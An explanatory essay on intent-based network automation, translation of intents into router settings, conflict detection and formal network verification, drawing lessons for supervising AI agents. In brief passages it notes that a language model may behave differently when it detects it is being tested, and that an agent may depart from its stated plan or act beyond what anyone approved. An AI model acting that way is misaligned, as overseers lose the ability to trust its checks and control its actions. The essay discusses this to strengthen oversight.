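# What intent-based and self-healing network management teaches about overseeing autonomous AI

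## How networks are managed by closed loops

In intent-based network management, engineers running telecommunications and cloud networks state the result they want, and software works out the device settings that should produce it. Self-healing management uses software to detect and diagnose faults, then fix them or compensate for them. Both depend on closed loops, in which software measures a system, compares the measurements with a goal, acts on the difference and measures again. Operators (the companies that run networks, and their engineers) have decades of practice with such loops and have published unusually detailed accounts of how some of them failed. People who supervise AI agents now face a similar task. They give software a goal, the software acts on its own, and someone has to find out whether the result is right. How much the experience with networks helps here is an open question,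 and the answer probably differs between parts of the loop.

### What a network consists of

A telecom network is a set of devices that pass traffic to one another over cable, fibre and radio. Ofcom (2024), the UK communications regulator, divides the infrastructure into four parts. The access network, or last mile, reaches homes, offices and phones. Aggregation, also called backhaul, gathers traffic from many access lines and carries it to the core. The core links the regions. Peering and interconnect join the operator's network to those of other operators. Mobile networks have a similar structure, which *Basic Architecture*, a chapter of the textbook 5G Mobile Networks, splits into a radio access network and a mobile core.

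Traffic travels in packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address, and devices called routers forward them from one to the next. A router starts with information only about the networks attached to it and gets the rest through routing protocols, in which neighbouring routers exchange lists of what they can reach. Between operators, routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) specifies that each router advertises to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can reach, with the list of networks that the path crosses. The receiving router chooses among these routes according to its operator's policy, and a router that can no longer use a route withdraws its advertisement.

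Networks had a limited form of self-healing long before intent-based management. When a link breaks, routers withdraw the routes that used it and send traffic another way without human help. But this repair restores only reachability. If the operator wanted to keep certain traffic off the surviving path but nobody put that restriction into the routing policy, the routers will send it there anyway.

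Programs and people mostly refer to machines by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates those names into the numerical addresses that routers need. Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026), in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, warn that if DNS fails, entire networks and their applications become unavailable or stop working. This can happen even when every cable and router is working.

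Engineers also divide a network by function into planes. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015) define them in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*. The data plane, which they prefer to call the "forwarding plane", forwards, drops or alters packets. The control plane determines which paths packets should take and sends those decisions to the devices. The management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. It changes the forwarding rules less often than the control plane does, but changes more of them at once. Traditionally, each router contained its own control plane, so the paths across a network depended on decisions made in many separate devices. Software-defined networking moves the control plane into a controller, a program that can direct many devices at once.

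A controller makes large-scale automation much easier, but it also lets a single mistake affect more of the network. Similarly, Ofcom's *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (2024) notes that as operators consolidate services onto fewer machines, each failure can have a wider impact. It also lists poor separation between the planes and weak detection of misconfiguration among the risks operators should assess.

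### From commands to intent

Engineers long managed networks one device at a time. They set each device's configuration, the settings that decide how it treats traffic, by typing commands or running scripts that typed the commands for them. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that scripts made routine work repeatable but could grow only as far as people could write, audit and maintain them. The paper also distinguishes open-loop automation, which executes predefined steps with no feedback to correct it, from closed-loop automation, in which the measured outcome can trigger a further correction. A script that pushes new settings to 500 routers and then exits is open-loop, even if the settings are sophisticated.

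Policy rules added feedback to network management. Each rule names an event, a condition and an action. For example, when the load on a link passes a threshold and the backup link is up, the rule moves some of the traffic across. Each rule is a small closed loop, and an operator can write it once for equipment from several vendors. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) explains that policies specify what to do in which circumstances, but not the outcome the engineer wanted. Suppose one rule moves traffic to the backup link to relieve congestion and another moves it back to save money. The rules don't include their purpose, which only the engineers know, so a person or some logic outside the policy system has to decide which rule takes priority.

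The remedy was to tell the software what it was meant to achieve. Telecom standards had long described business goals passing down through layers of management, but the version that shaped later work came from autonomic computing, which IBM proposed in 2001. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) argued that computing systems would soon be too complex for even the most skilled people to install, tune and maintain. They proposed that administrators supply high-level objectives and that systems configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves accordingly.

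The basic unit in their design pairs a managed element, which could be anything from a printer to a database, with an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses its measurements, plans a response and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. Further monitoring shows whether the response worked. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) report in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that this monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop is still a reference model for closed-loop network automation.

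Kephart and Chess illustrate the loop with an accounting system that installs an upgrade made of five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then combines the log files with a record of which modules depend on which, infers that one of the three modules caused the errors, and sends a ticket to a human developer. The system could restore service before the cause was known only because the old version was still there and someone had written tests that could detect wrong output.

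They also warned that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human error but magnify the consequences of any error people did make in specifying goals. Tracing such an error would be hard because a goal affects settings only indirectly. They therefore saw two engineering problems: getting the goals right, and making systems behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

### What counts as intent

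Clemm and colleagues define intent as the operational goals a network should meet and the outcomes it should deliver, stated "in a declarative manner without specifying how to achieve or implement them". One of their examples is an instruction to keep a given customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if service gets worse. Any path that avoids the equipment is allowed. The instruction also establishes in advance that avoiding the equipment takes priority over service quality, and the policy rules above could not set such a priority.

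One counter-example is an instruction to set up a virtual private network (a private connection over shared lines) with a tunnel from A to B over path P. This is configuration rather than intent, because it names the path. If path P fails, software given only this instruction cannot tell whether the engineer cared about the path or only wanted A and B connected.

The definition, published as RFC 9315, is a research group's consensus, not an industry standard. Others use the word more loosely, and Clemm and colleagues complain of "intent-washing", in which older products are relabelled as intent-based. A vendor's use of the label is therefore weak evidence that its product measures whether the network is meeting the intent.

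### One intent, two loops

Clemm and colleagues describe a life cycle with two halves: fulfilment, which turns intent into configuration and applies it, and assurance, which checks whether the running network still meets the intent. Each half spans the people who use the system, the software that translates for them, and the network itself.

| | People | Translating software | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
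| Fulfilment | State and refine the intent | Translate it, plan, produce settings | Configure devices |
| Assurance | Read reports | Analyse measurements, compare them with the intent, summarise | Monitor and measure |

Suppose the customer in the intent about the vendor is a group of hospitals. An engineer enters the request, but the software cannot act on it yet because the request does not list the group's sites or specify what to do if no other path exists. Clemm and colleagues expect a dialogue in which the software prompts the engineer for the missing details and the engineer confirms a refined version. The software stores the confirmed intent as the reference for every later check. It then computes paths that avoid the vendor's routers, turns them into settings for each device and applies them in a coordinated order.

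Assurance begins once the settings are live and continues for as long as the intent is in force. Devices send telemetry, which is data about themselves and the traffic they carry. The software uses it to work out which paths the hospitals' packets actually take. Over the following months, engineers add links and adjust routing for unrelated reasons, and one flow after another ends up passing through the vendor's equipment. This gradual departure from an intent the network once met is called intent drift. The software finds the discrepancy, computes new paths, reconfigures the routers and measures again, all without human involvement. Clemm and colleagues call this the inner loop.

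The outer loop includes people. The software summarizes its measurements in the engineer's own terms, reporting that traffic is staying off the vendor's equipment but delays are longer. Hospitals also complain that video consultations have become hard to follow. The engineer revises the intent to let video cross the vendor's routers when the delay would otherwise exceed a limit, and the new version goes through both loops. When the operator retires the last of that vendor's routers, someone retracts the intent.

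The inner loop could not have found the problem with the video calls, because it was succeeding by its own measure. People had to notice that the stated goal no longer matched what the operator wanted, and in this story they noticed partly because of a telephone call from outside the system. The report alone might not have revealed the mismatch, since the software that acts on the network also selects what the report contains. The software also learns which actions work best from assurance results fed back into fulfilment. A blind spot in the monitoring would therefore hide a failure and also teach the planner that it was a success.

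Clemm and colleagues propose safeguards against faulty intent. The system should detect abnormal behaviour, fall back to an earlier safe state, contain errors that automation would amplify, and vary how closely people supervise it. Intent that protects the network's own security should sit at a deeper level that ordinary operations cannot change. The document contains no trial of these principles, so evidence on whether they work has to come from operating practice and outages.

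### What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, which might search files, run commands or change a router's settings. According to Zhang and colleagues, the workflow around the model fetches context, calls tools, tracks state between steps, validates intermediate outputs and recovers from failed actions. This is a closed loop in which a language model does most of the analysis and planning.

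Supervising an agent means doing for that loop roughly what the engineer does for the network. Someone sets the task and decides which tools the agent may use. Someone, or some other program, watches the actions, holds back those that need approval, checks the finished work and can stop the agent or reverse what it did. For networks, Zhang and colleagues tie trust to agreement between what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to execute. An agent may diagnose a router fault correctly every time and still have no reliable means of confirming that its repair worked, in which case its authority should probably stop at giving advice. (Operators grade such authority in levels.)

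Some operators maintain a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network that they keep up to date with live data, and a controller can try an action there first. Belter and Głąbowski caution that the twin predicts only what will probably happen. Even when the prediction is good, whether the action should go ahead under present conditions is a separate decision.

### Judging whether a network practice transfers

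A claim that a network practice would help with AI agents can be based on an experiment with agents, an incident, or only an analogy. Four questions help to judge how far an analogy applies. They come from what a network loop needs to work, so they also rely on analogy, and experiments with agents could show that they are incomplete.

Some goals can be stated so that a machine can check whether they have been met. A program with a map of the network can test whether the hospitals' packets cross a given vendor's routers. Network goals are not always this easy to check. Clemm and colleagues give an example of an intent to take extra measurements whenever delay fluctuates "significantly", and somebody has to decide what that means. Kephart and Chess noted that even a goal as simple as "maximize utility" requires a person to write a complicated function that weighs several attributes. Tasks for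 AI agents vary in the same way. A machine can check "make this program pass its tests", but it mostly can't check "write a fair summary of this dispute".

A network operator can check results independently of the device being supervised. Devices report on themselves through telemetry, but the operator can also send test packets across the network from outside, or compare one router's counters with its neighbour's. With an AI agent, the easiest evidence to collect is often the agent's own statement that it has finished. Logs written by other software independently record which commands the agent ran, but they are weaker evidence of whether those commands achieved anything.

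Undoing a wrong action limits the harm only if it happens soon enough. The accounting system could go back to its old version within minutes. Total harm depends on how fast damage accumulates, multiplied by the time it takes to notice and reverse the error, so a perfect rollback that starts six hours late may prevent little of the harm. Some harm can't be undone at all. For example, restoring a router's configuration does not put through the emergency calls that failed in the meantime. Mistakes are easier to reverse for an agent that edits files under version control than for one that sends emails or pays invoices.

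A router does not forward packets more carefully because an engineer is measuring it, and network assurance implicitly relies on this. A language model, however, may find signs in its input that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. If it does, a passed check is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is checking, and running the same check more often does not solve the problem.

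## Translating intent into configuration

Translation turns an engineer's request, usually a sentence, into the exact settings a router needs. The steps are taking in the request, asking for missing details, writing a structured record, comparing it with intents already in force, dividing the work between parts of the network, and producing settings for each device. Mistakes at this stage are hard to find because later checks compare the network with the record, not with what the engineer meant.

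Clemm and colleagues describe the process as "one touch but not one shot". The engineer states the intent once and the system does the rest, but it may take several rounds of questions and corrections to make the intent precise enough to use. They call the set of confirmed intents the single source of truth, and all later checks use it as their reference. Lower layers also take their goals from it, so engineers can trace a setting back to its purpose. But if someone confirms a misreading of the intent, the network will look healthy when it matches that misreading.

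### From a sentence to settings

*IT with intent* (Ramsay, 2026) gives a typical request, in which a customer wants a service to have "sub-10 millisecond latency for all London users during peak hours, Monday to Friday". Latency is the time packets take to arrive. Suppose the service streams video games from servers in Frankfurt.

The request is ambiguous. London users could be people connected to masts in London or customers with London billing addresses. Nobody has defined peak hours. Latency could mean one-way or round-trip delay, and the limit could apply to the average or to nearly every packet. The two records below both fit the request.

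| Field | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Phones connected to London masts | Phones connected to London masts |
| Traffic | The game service | The game service |
| Measured between | Phone and the edge of the operator's core, one way | Phone and game server, round trip |
| Limit | Average below 10 ms | 99% of packets below 10 ms |
| Hours | Monday to Friday, 17:00–22:00 | Monday to Friday, 17:00–22:00 |
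| If unattainable | Tell the engineer | Tell the engineer |

Under the first reading, the software divides the 10 milliseconds between domains, the separately managed parts of the network. It might allow 6 for the radio link, 2 for the lines that carry traffic to the core and 1 for the core itself, with 1 in reserve. The controller for each domain then works out settings that stay within its share.

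Routing settings put the game's packets on the shortest path with enough capacity, even if a longer one is cheaper. Queueing matters just as much. A link that carries 1 gigabit per second needs 8 milliseconds to clear a 1-megabyte backlog, so a game packet waiting behind that backlog would use up most of its allowed delay. Routers at the edge therefore mark the game's packets, and every router on the path sends marked packets ahead of the rest. A cap of, say, a fifth of each link's capacity keeps them from crowding out other traffic. The software writes these rules in each vendor's command syntax and schedules them for weekday evenings.

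Under the second reading, the operator would probably have to put game servers in London and route players to them. Frankfurt is about 640 km from London and light in fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 6.4 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. Queue settings can't reduce that delay, and the radio link in both directions and every router on the way would have to fit into the remaining 3.6 milliseconds, which is probably not feasible. The same sentence can thus lead to a few new queue rules or to a new server site, and both records are complete and valid.

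### Asking for what is missing

Requests can be ambiguous because they lack a value or because they describe the task unclearly, for example in another vendor's terms. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) looked for signs of each in how widely a small language model spread its probability over possible next words. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, trained further to write switch commands. A wide spread on values tended to go with missing values, and a wide spread on command keywords with unclear descriptions. A system could use this difference to decide which clarifying question to ask. The model was weak, however, producing exactly the right command about 20% of the time from the request alone and 67% of the time when it also received the command's general form.

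*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends asking a few questions that each call for a definite kind of answer, and writing the answers into the intent record before generating any settings. *TopoIntent* (2026), which turns security requirements into network layouts, instead uses a validation step that fills missing fields with defaults and replaces unknown values with the closest permitted ones. If a device refers to a zone that doesn't exist, the step puts the device in the first zone available. The output then fits the schema, the formal definition of which fields and values a record may contain, but a plausible default hides an error that anyone could have seen if the field had been left empty. The access-control pipeline in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) is safer because it stops and reports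 what is missing to the administrator if it cannot identify who may do what to which resource.

A model can also get names wrong. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) describes a model that was told to keep health data in the EU and used the label "eu_region", which did not exist in the system. Xumi, the tool in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025), reduces this risk with a table that links names to real network addresses. Engineers also approve the model's interpretation before the tool generates any rules.

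Some requests are clear on their own and become ambiguous only when combined with the existing configuration. Routers often hold ordered lists of rules and apply the first one that matches. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 for a rule accepting routes to a certain block of addresses that carry a certain tag. GPT-4 wrote the rule correctly, but the router already had a rule rejecting routes that pass through particular networks, and some routes match both. The router accepts those routes if the new rule is at the top of the list and rejects them if it is at the bottom.

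Their prototype, Clarify, finds such a route and shows the engineer both outcomes. The engineer can choose the right one without knowing the list. In the full algorithm, each choice eliminates half of the remaining positions, so placing a new rule that overlaps with 100 others would take about seven choices. The prototype can only place a new rule at the top or bottom of the list. Overlaps are common. Of 237 packet-filtering lists in a large cloud network, 69 contained overlapping rules and 48 had more than 20 overlaps.

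### Checking for conflicts with existing intents

A complete record can still contradict something the operator has already promised. *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a simulated mobile network divided into slices, which are virtual networks that each have a share of the capacity. The first request was to reduce one slice's data rate for ten minutes. Two minutes later, a second request was to reduce a different slice's rate, and the controller replaced the first policy with the second, although neither request called for that.

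*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tests how well language models find conflicts before deployment. Its benchmark has 2,224 synthetic cases on campus, enterprise and wide-area networks, including 437 conflicts. For example, a standing policy blocks a student dormitory and a new request gives one computer access. These conflict only if the computer belongs to the dormitory, which the wording doesn't reveal. In a first comparison, a GPT-4.1 model trained for the task missed 57% of conflicts (the abstract gives 35–48% for such models). A random forest, an older type of classifier, used features chosen by people and missed only 6%, but it raised more false alarms. When the researchers changed the mix of services, the F1 score of a detector of this older kind fell from about 0.85 to 0.55. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of conflicts caught, and a perfect score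 is 1.

The NetInspector system gives a language model six tools for looking up facts about the network:

- which computers belong to a group
- which path the traffic takes
- which filtering devices are on that path
- which access rule applies
- what bandwidth limits exist
- whether two time windows overlap

The model can give a verdict only after at least one lookup. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full system missed 19 conflicts, compared with 172 for a simple prompt, and raised 29 false alarms, compared with 57. The benefit depended on the model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed more conflicts in the full system (116) than with the simple prompt (72), though its false alarms fell from 573 to 83. The paper's text gives a miss rate of about 3%, but its counts work out to 4% for the best model and 27% for the worst. These are small or older models, so the finding that lookups usually help is more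 useful than the exact rates.

To save time, the system compares a request only with policies that mention one of the same groups, hosts or services, which removes about 90% of comparisons. But a filter based on names could miss some conflicts, such as one in the paper's own examples between two flows that have different endpoints but pass through the same router. The paper also counts a guarantee of 40 megabits per second and a cap of 60 for the same group as a conflict if the link carries only 50. An engineer could reasonably allow both, because a cap reserves no capacity. The measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how the researchers defined a conflict.

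### Templates, compilers and language models

Operators automated translation long before language models. With templates, software fills in the blanks in prewritten settings. With compilers, software uses fixed rules to turn an intent written in a formal language into settings. Both methods give the same output for the same input, and neither produces a made-up address. However, Mondal and colleagues note that someone has to find the template that suits a request or learn the formal language, and that some compilers regenerate the whole configuration after a small change. Language models accept ordinary sentences but may translate them wrongly.

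*Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) compared approaches to a related problem, deciding where to run software across cloud and edge computers. A parser with handwritten rules reached an F1 score of 0.67 and took less than a millisecond. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.76 with the best of four prompting methods. The same model reached 0.94 inside the full system, so the gain came from the steps around the model. In that system, the model extracts the constraints, a retrieval step finds current values such as the highest available bandwidth in monitoring data, and a validator rejects whatever the schema does not support. The full system typically took a little over two seconds. It also rejected 192 of 195 invalid requests, which included one for a machine with both the highest and the lowest memory use.

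Hossain and Aljoby (2026), in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks*, propose a similar pipeline for the whole path from written intent to configured network. A language model writes a policy that must fit a schema. If validation fails, the model gets a correction prompt and tries again. The pipeline then checks the policy against active intents, tries to resolve any conflicts and refers those it can't resolve to the operator. An adapter for each domain applies the policy, and the pipeline checks whether it took effect. The paper, a doctoral research plan from March 2026, reports no error rates. It also does not settle how to activate a policy safely when one domain rejects or delays its part.

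Bimo and colleagues do give numbers for a similar design from the same month. One model extracts the intent, a second compares it with the whole conversation and sends back only the fields that are wrong, and the system then writes a contract stating the target, the size of the change and the permitted mechanism. On 500 requests about network slices, a single model acting directly made 16 errors and the contract pipeline made one. The researchers wrote all the requests for one narrow kind of task, so the result is probably close to a best case. Operators seem cautious. In Ramsay's survey of 110 people at 72 companies, 32% said that AI for translating business intent was not advanced enough yet, and only 5% expected to deliver intent-based services within the year.

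### Valid output with the wrong meaning

A schema check catches a missing field, an unknown field name, or a word where a number belongs, but it usually can't catch a wrong number. Alsamarneh and Alhussein compare two commands that differ only in their endings, "mac-limit 10" and "mac-limit 1". Both are valid, but the first lets ten device addresses use a switch port and the second lets only one. They score 0.933 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. Zhang, Hu and Gu also use ROUGE-1 to evaluate translation, so it is hard to know what their F1 score for the trained GPT-4.1 (0.86 in their table, 0.67 in their text) means in practice.

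Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, measured the difference between valid form and correct meaning. They used a language model to translate 714 sentences from requirements documents into formal rules about who may do what. Restricting its output with a grammar reduced the share of unusable results from 4.5% to zero, but the share that exactly matched the reference answers hardly changed, from 44.1% to 44.5%. Exact matching undercounts correct results because a sentence often has several correct translations. When the researchers judged meaning instead, 95.7% of the results were faithful to their sentence. Structural checks found 11 of 120 rules with a deliberate error, such as access to a whole patient record when the sentence allowed access only to the patient's identifier.

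The researchers then used a fixed template to turn each rule back into an English sentence, and asked a language model whether the original sentence stated that rule. This check caught 109 of the 120 planted errors. On the system's real output, this check and five simple rule checks together sent 75 of the 714 sentences to human review, and those 75 contained 26 of the 31 errors. In three of the five missed errors, the rule had lost a condition. A person could find most of the errors by reviewing about a tenth of the sentences, but readers also tend to overlook lost conditions.

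Meaning can also be lost after a correct translation. The enforcement software in this study cannot evaluate conditions, so the ordinary export made 98 of 715 permissions unconditional. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves these permissions out, so that the software denies them unless another program checks the condition. Formal checks on the finished configuration can find some of these errors, but only if someone has stated the property that should hold.

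### Wrong and forged intents

Accurate translation does not help if the intent is wrong or comes from an attacker. Clemm and colleagues warn that an insider could forge an intent that disables security mechanisms and enables larger attacks. They want systems to accept intents only from authenticated and authorised users and to detect tampering. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (Zacarias, Grunewald and colleagues, 2026) also proposes linking every intent to a verified identity, logging all operations on intents, and restricting the language people use to state them, since vague wording allows loopholes.

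Clemm and colleagues propose a protected level for security rules. These rules override ordinary intents when necessary, and people can change them only through specially secured operations. Suppose one such rule keeps the operator's management traffic separate from customers' traffic. An engineer who requests priority for the game service can't weaken that separation, however they word the request, and neither can an attacker who steals that engineer's ordinary login.

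Even an honest mistake can spread, because intents omit many details and automation applies the software's inferences to many devices at once. Clemm and colleagues want systems to contain this error amplification. If the software interpreted "London users" as all users, routers across the country would give priority to far more traffic than the engineer intended. The cap on priority traffic would limit the harm even if nobody noticed the mistake, because the rest of each link would still be available to other traffic.

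### Instructing AI agents

People who instruct an AI agent face the same translation problem, but often nobody writes the interpretation down. Before acting, an agent could state what it will change, what it will leave alone and what will count as finished, so that the user could correct a misreading. The results of Habib and colleagues support this kind of check for language-model translation of access rules. Its use for agents' tasks in general rests on an imperfect analogy, because the sentences in that study came from the rules that the software would enforce, whereas an agent can depart from its own summary of its plan.

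One way round this is to turn the instructions into constraints that other software enforces. *COVENANT* (2026) compiled ordinary-language instructions into a workflow and checked an agent's steps against it. In 3,000 paired runs, this method turned 1,081 failures into successes and 184 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 43% to 73%. The experiment supports using explicit constraints, but the compiler doesn't guarantee that the workflow captures what the instructions meant, and a wrong constraint would hold the agent to the wrong task.

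*IntAgent* (Soliman, Refaey and colleagues, 2026) combined several safeguards in an agent for a test 5G network. Software checked whether a request was feasible, validated the parameters of each tool call and asked a person to confirm changes that could affect the network. The agent completed both of the tasks described, but Soliman and colleagues report that its small language model regularly hallucinated. Two tasks are too few to show how much the safeguards help.

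The case for protected higher-level rules rests only on analogy. A rule in an agent's prompt is weaker than a protected network intent, because the model reads it together with the user's request and any documents it opens, and may give it too little weight. A closer equivalent would be a payment tool that blocks transfers above a fixed sum, whatever the model writes. That limit would also hold if the agent mistook an instruction for permission to do something nobody approved.

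The main obstacle is vocabulary. Network intents mostly use a small set of measurable quantities, such as latency, bandwidth, reachability, location and time, so software can list what a request leaves out and sometimes compute a case where two readings differ, as Clarify does. If someone tells an agent to "tidy up the customer database", there is no agreed list of fields, so working out which question to ask is much harder. Even a fixed set of fields doesn't prevent misreadings. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that take food orders, the strongest model's output always fitted the schema but got the meaning right only 81–83% of the time. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, another model ordered two with avocado.

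## Checking a change before it is made

Once software has turned an intent into configuration, the operator can check the settings before any router uses them. Operators often care about an invariant, a property that must hold in every permitted state. For example, no packet from a hospital's guest Wi-Fi may ever reach the servers that hold patient records. Network verification proves or refutes this claim for all packets by calculation, whereas sending test packets through a lab copy of the network shows only what happens to those packets.

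### Proving a property for every packet

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) represents a packet by its header, the part that carries its addresses and other delivery information. It ignores the packet's contents because most devices decide what to do with a packet from its header alone. A header is a string of L ones and zeros, so each header is one of 2^L points in a finite space. A pattern such as 10xxxxxx, where x is either 0 or 1, describes a set of headers, in this case all 64 eight-bit headers that begin with 10.

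Each device is a function that takes the set of headers arriving on one port and gives the set that leaves on each other port, sometimes with a few bits rewritten. A filter removes part of a set, and a cable passes a set on unchanged. To find out which packets can get from one place to another, the software starts with all possible headers, applies the function of each device along every path, and collects whatever arrives. If nothing arrives, no packet can get there.

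Much of the work is finding where two patterns overlap, one bit at a time. An x combined with a 0 or a 1 gives that bit. If one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, the whole overlap is empty. The overlap of 101101xx and 10xxxxxx is therefore 101101xx, while 11xxxxxx and 10xxxxxx have no overlap because their second bits differ.

Suppose a hospital network has three routers, A, B and C, and its packet headers contain only an eight-bit destination address. The guest Wi-Fi connects to A. The records servers, at addresses 10xxxxxx, and the public web servers, at 11xxxxxx, connect to C. Addresses that begin with 0 are on the internet. Router A sends traffic for both groups of servers through B, where a filter drops everything addressed to 10xxxxxx. However, an engineer testing a new cable once gave A a direct route to C for the four addresses 101101xx, and nobody removed the route. Routers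 follow the most specific route that matches, so A uses the direct one for those four addresses.

| Stage | Headers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Guests can send | xxxxxxxx | 256 |
| A sends to the internet | 0xxxxxxx | 128 |
| A sends to B | 1xxxxxxx except 101101xx | 124 |
| A sends directly to C | 101101xx | 4 |
| B sends to C after filtering | 11xxxxxx | 64 |
| Reach the records servers through B | none | 0 |
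| Reach the records servers directly from A | 101101xx | 4 |

The filter works, but guests can still reach four records servers because packets to those servers never pass through it. An engineer who tested five different records addresses at random would miss all four about 72% of the time and conclude that guests were blocked. If the engineer deletes the test route, the last row becomes empty, and the calculation proves for all 256 headers that guests cannot reach the records.

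With eight bits, the engineer could try every header. In ordinary internet traffic, the source and destination addresses take up 64 bits, and trying every combination at a million packets per second would take more than half a million years. The time needed for the calculation with sets depends on the number of rules instead. Kazemian and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly as d × R², where d is the largest number of devices that a packet crosses and R is the largest number of rules in one router. The estimate assumes that each piece of a set matches only a few rules at the next device. In the worst case, the number of pieces multiplies at every step, but the researchers argue that this rarely happens in networks built to connect people.

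The method also handles devices that rewrite headers. Even if two customers have separate address ranges on every link, a device that translates addresses can move one customer's packet into the other's range. To catch this, the software calculates every header that one customer's rules can produce at each port and looks for overlaps with the other customer's range. It can also run the functions backwards to find which packets would cause an overlap.

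### From snapshots to checks before deployment

Kazemian and colleagues tried their tools on a snapshot of the router tables and configuration from Stanford University's backbone network, which had about 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. On a laptop, the software took two and a half minutes to build the model, a little over nine minutes to search for loops from 30 ports, and 13 seconds to answer a typical reachability question. It found that packets for ten addresses could loop between two virtual local networks. A protocol prevented loops inside each of these networks, but staff had defined the networks by hand and no protocol covered the two together. Test packets could easily have missed the loops, which stayed hidden until entries that the switches had learned from recent traffic expired.

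A snapshot shows only errors that are already in the network, and it misses any that come and go between snapshots. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) checks each forwarding rule before it reaches a device, by intercepting it between the controller of a software-defined network and the network's devices. VeriFlow first finds the groups of packets that the new rule affects. Each device treats all packets in a group the same way. For each group, VeriFlow draws a graph of where the packets would go and tests the invariants on it. In the hospital, the test route would have affected a single group, the four headers 101101xx. VeriFlow would have followed them from A to C to the records servers, and it could have blocked the route before A received it. Engineers decide for each invariant whether a violation blocks the rule or only raises an alarm.

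Khurshid and colleagues replayed 90,000 recorded internet routing updates on a simulated network of 172 routers. A check took 0.38 milliseconds on average, mainly because 94.5% of the resulting changes affected only one group of packets. Removing a link usually changed more than 1,000 groups, and the check then took 1.15 seconds on average and up to 4 seconds. For changes this large, VeriFlow may have to install the rules first and check them afterwards. The researchers point out that nobody can block a link failure anyway, and that a change affecting so many groups could set off an alarm by itself. But a controller can also make a change that large by mistake, and an operator would especially want to block it.

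In many networks, the routers work out the forwarding tables among themselves, so there is no central controller to intercept. Batfish checks these networks using their configuration files. Fogel, Fung and colleagues describe its first version in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*. Engineers give it the configuration of every router and an assumed environment, which specifies which links are up and which routes neighbouring networks advertise. It then simulates the routing protocols, derives the forwarding tables and checks them. Engineers can therefore test what a new configuration would do after a failure that has not happened yet.

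In a simplified version of a real university's configuration, two routers connect the network to a customer that owns two blocks of addresses, but the second router's list of acceptable routes leaves out one block. Nobody notices, because the first router carries that traffic. If the first router fails, that block loses its connection even though the second router's link still works. Batfish checks for such differences by default, without anyone having to state an invariant. On two large university networks, it found many violations of its default checks, and the universities' engineers confirmed most of them as errors.

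*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) measures the performance of a rewritten version of the tool on 11 real networks with 75 to 2,735 devices. On the largest network, which had nearly 16 million routes, the tool took five minutes to read the configuration files, derive the tables and answer 100 questions about reachability. The paper also describes an engineer who expected to edit two devices to change how a network connected to its internet provider. Repeated checks showed that the change required edits to ten.

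Batfish derives one set of tables for each environment, but routing can sometimes settle in more than one way. Brown and colleagues give the example of two border routers that each prefer routes through the other, so the outcome depends on which router first receives a route to a destination. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents Minesweeper, which turns the configuration into a logical formula for the stable states that routing can reach. If none of these states violates a property, that property holds however routing settles. Beckett and colleagues checked four properties of 152 networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations, some potentially serious security weaknesses.

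Microsoft has used verification in its Azure cloud since 2013. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes two tools, SecGuru, which checks access rules, and RCDC, which checks forwarding tables. According to Microsoft, SecGuru replaced manual reviews of what an update to the rules would do. The tools avoid keeping a snapshot of the whole network. Instead, software derives a local contract for each device from the datacentre's design. A contract might require a router to send traffic for a certain rack out through one of four links. If every device meets its contract, the datacentre as a whole has the intended property, so Microsoft can check the devices separately and in parallel. This works because the datacentres follow a known design, and deriving the contracts from that design also spares engineers from writing each invariant themselves.

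### Where a proof can mislead

A verifier checks only the invariants that someone has stated or built in. The hospital's proof does not cover whether guests can reach the payroll system. It would also succeed if router A dropped every packet, because then no guest could reach the records. To rule that out, someone has to add an invariant that guests must be able to reach the internet.

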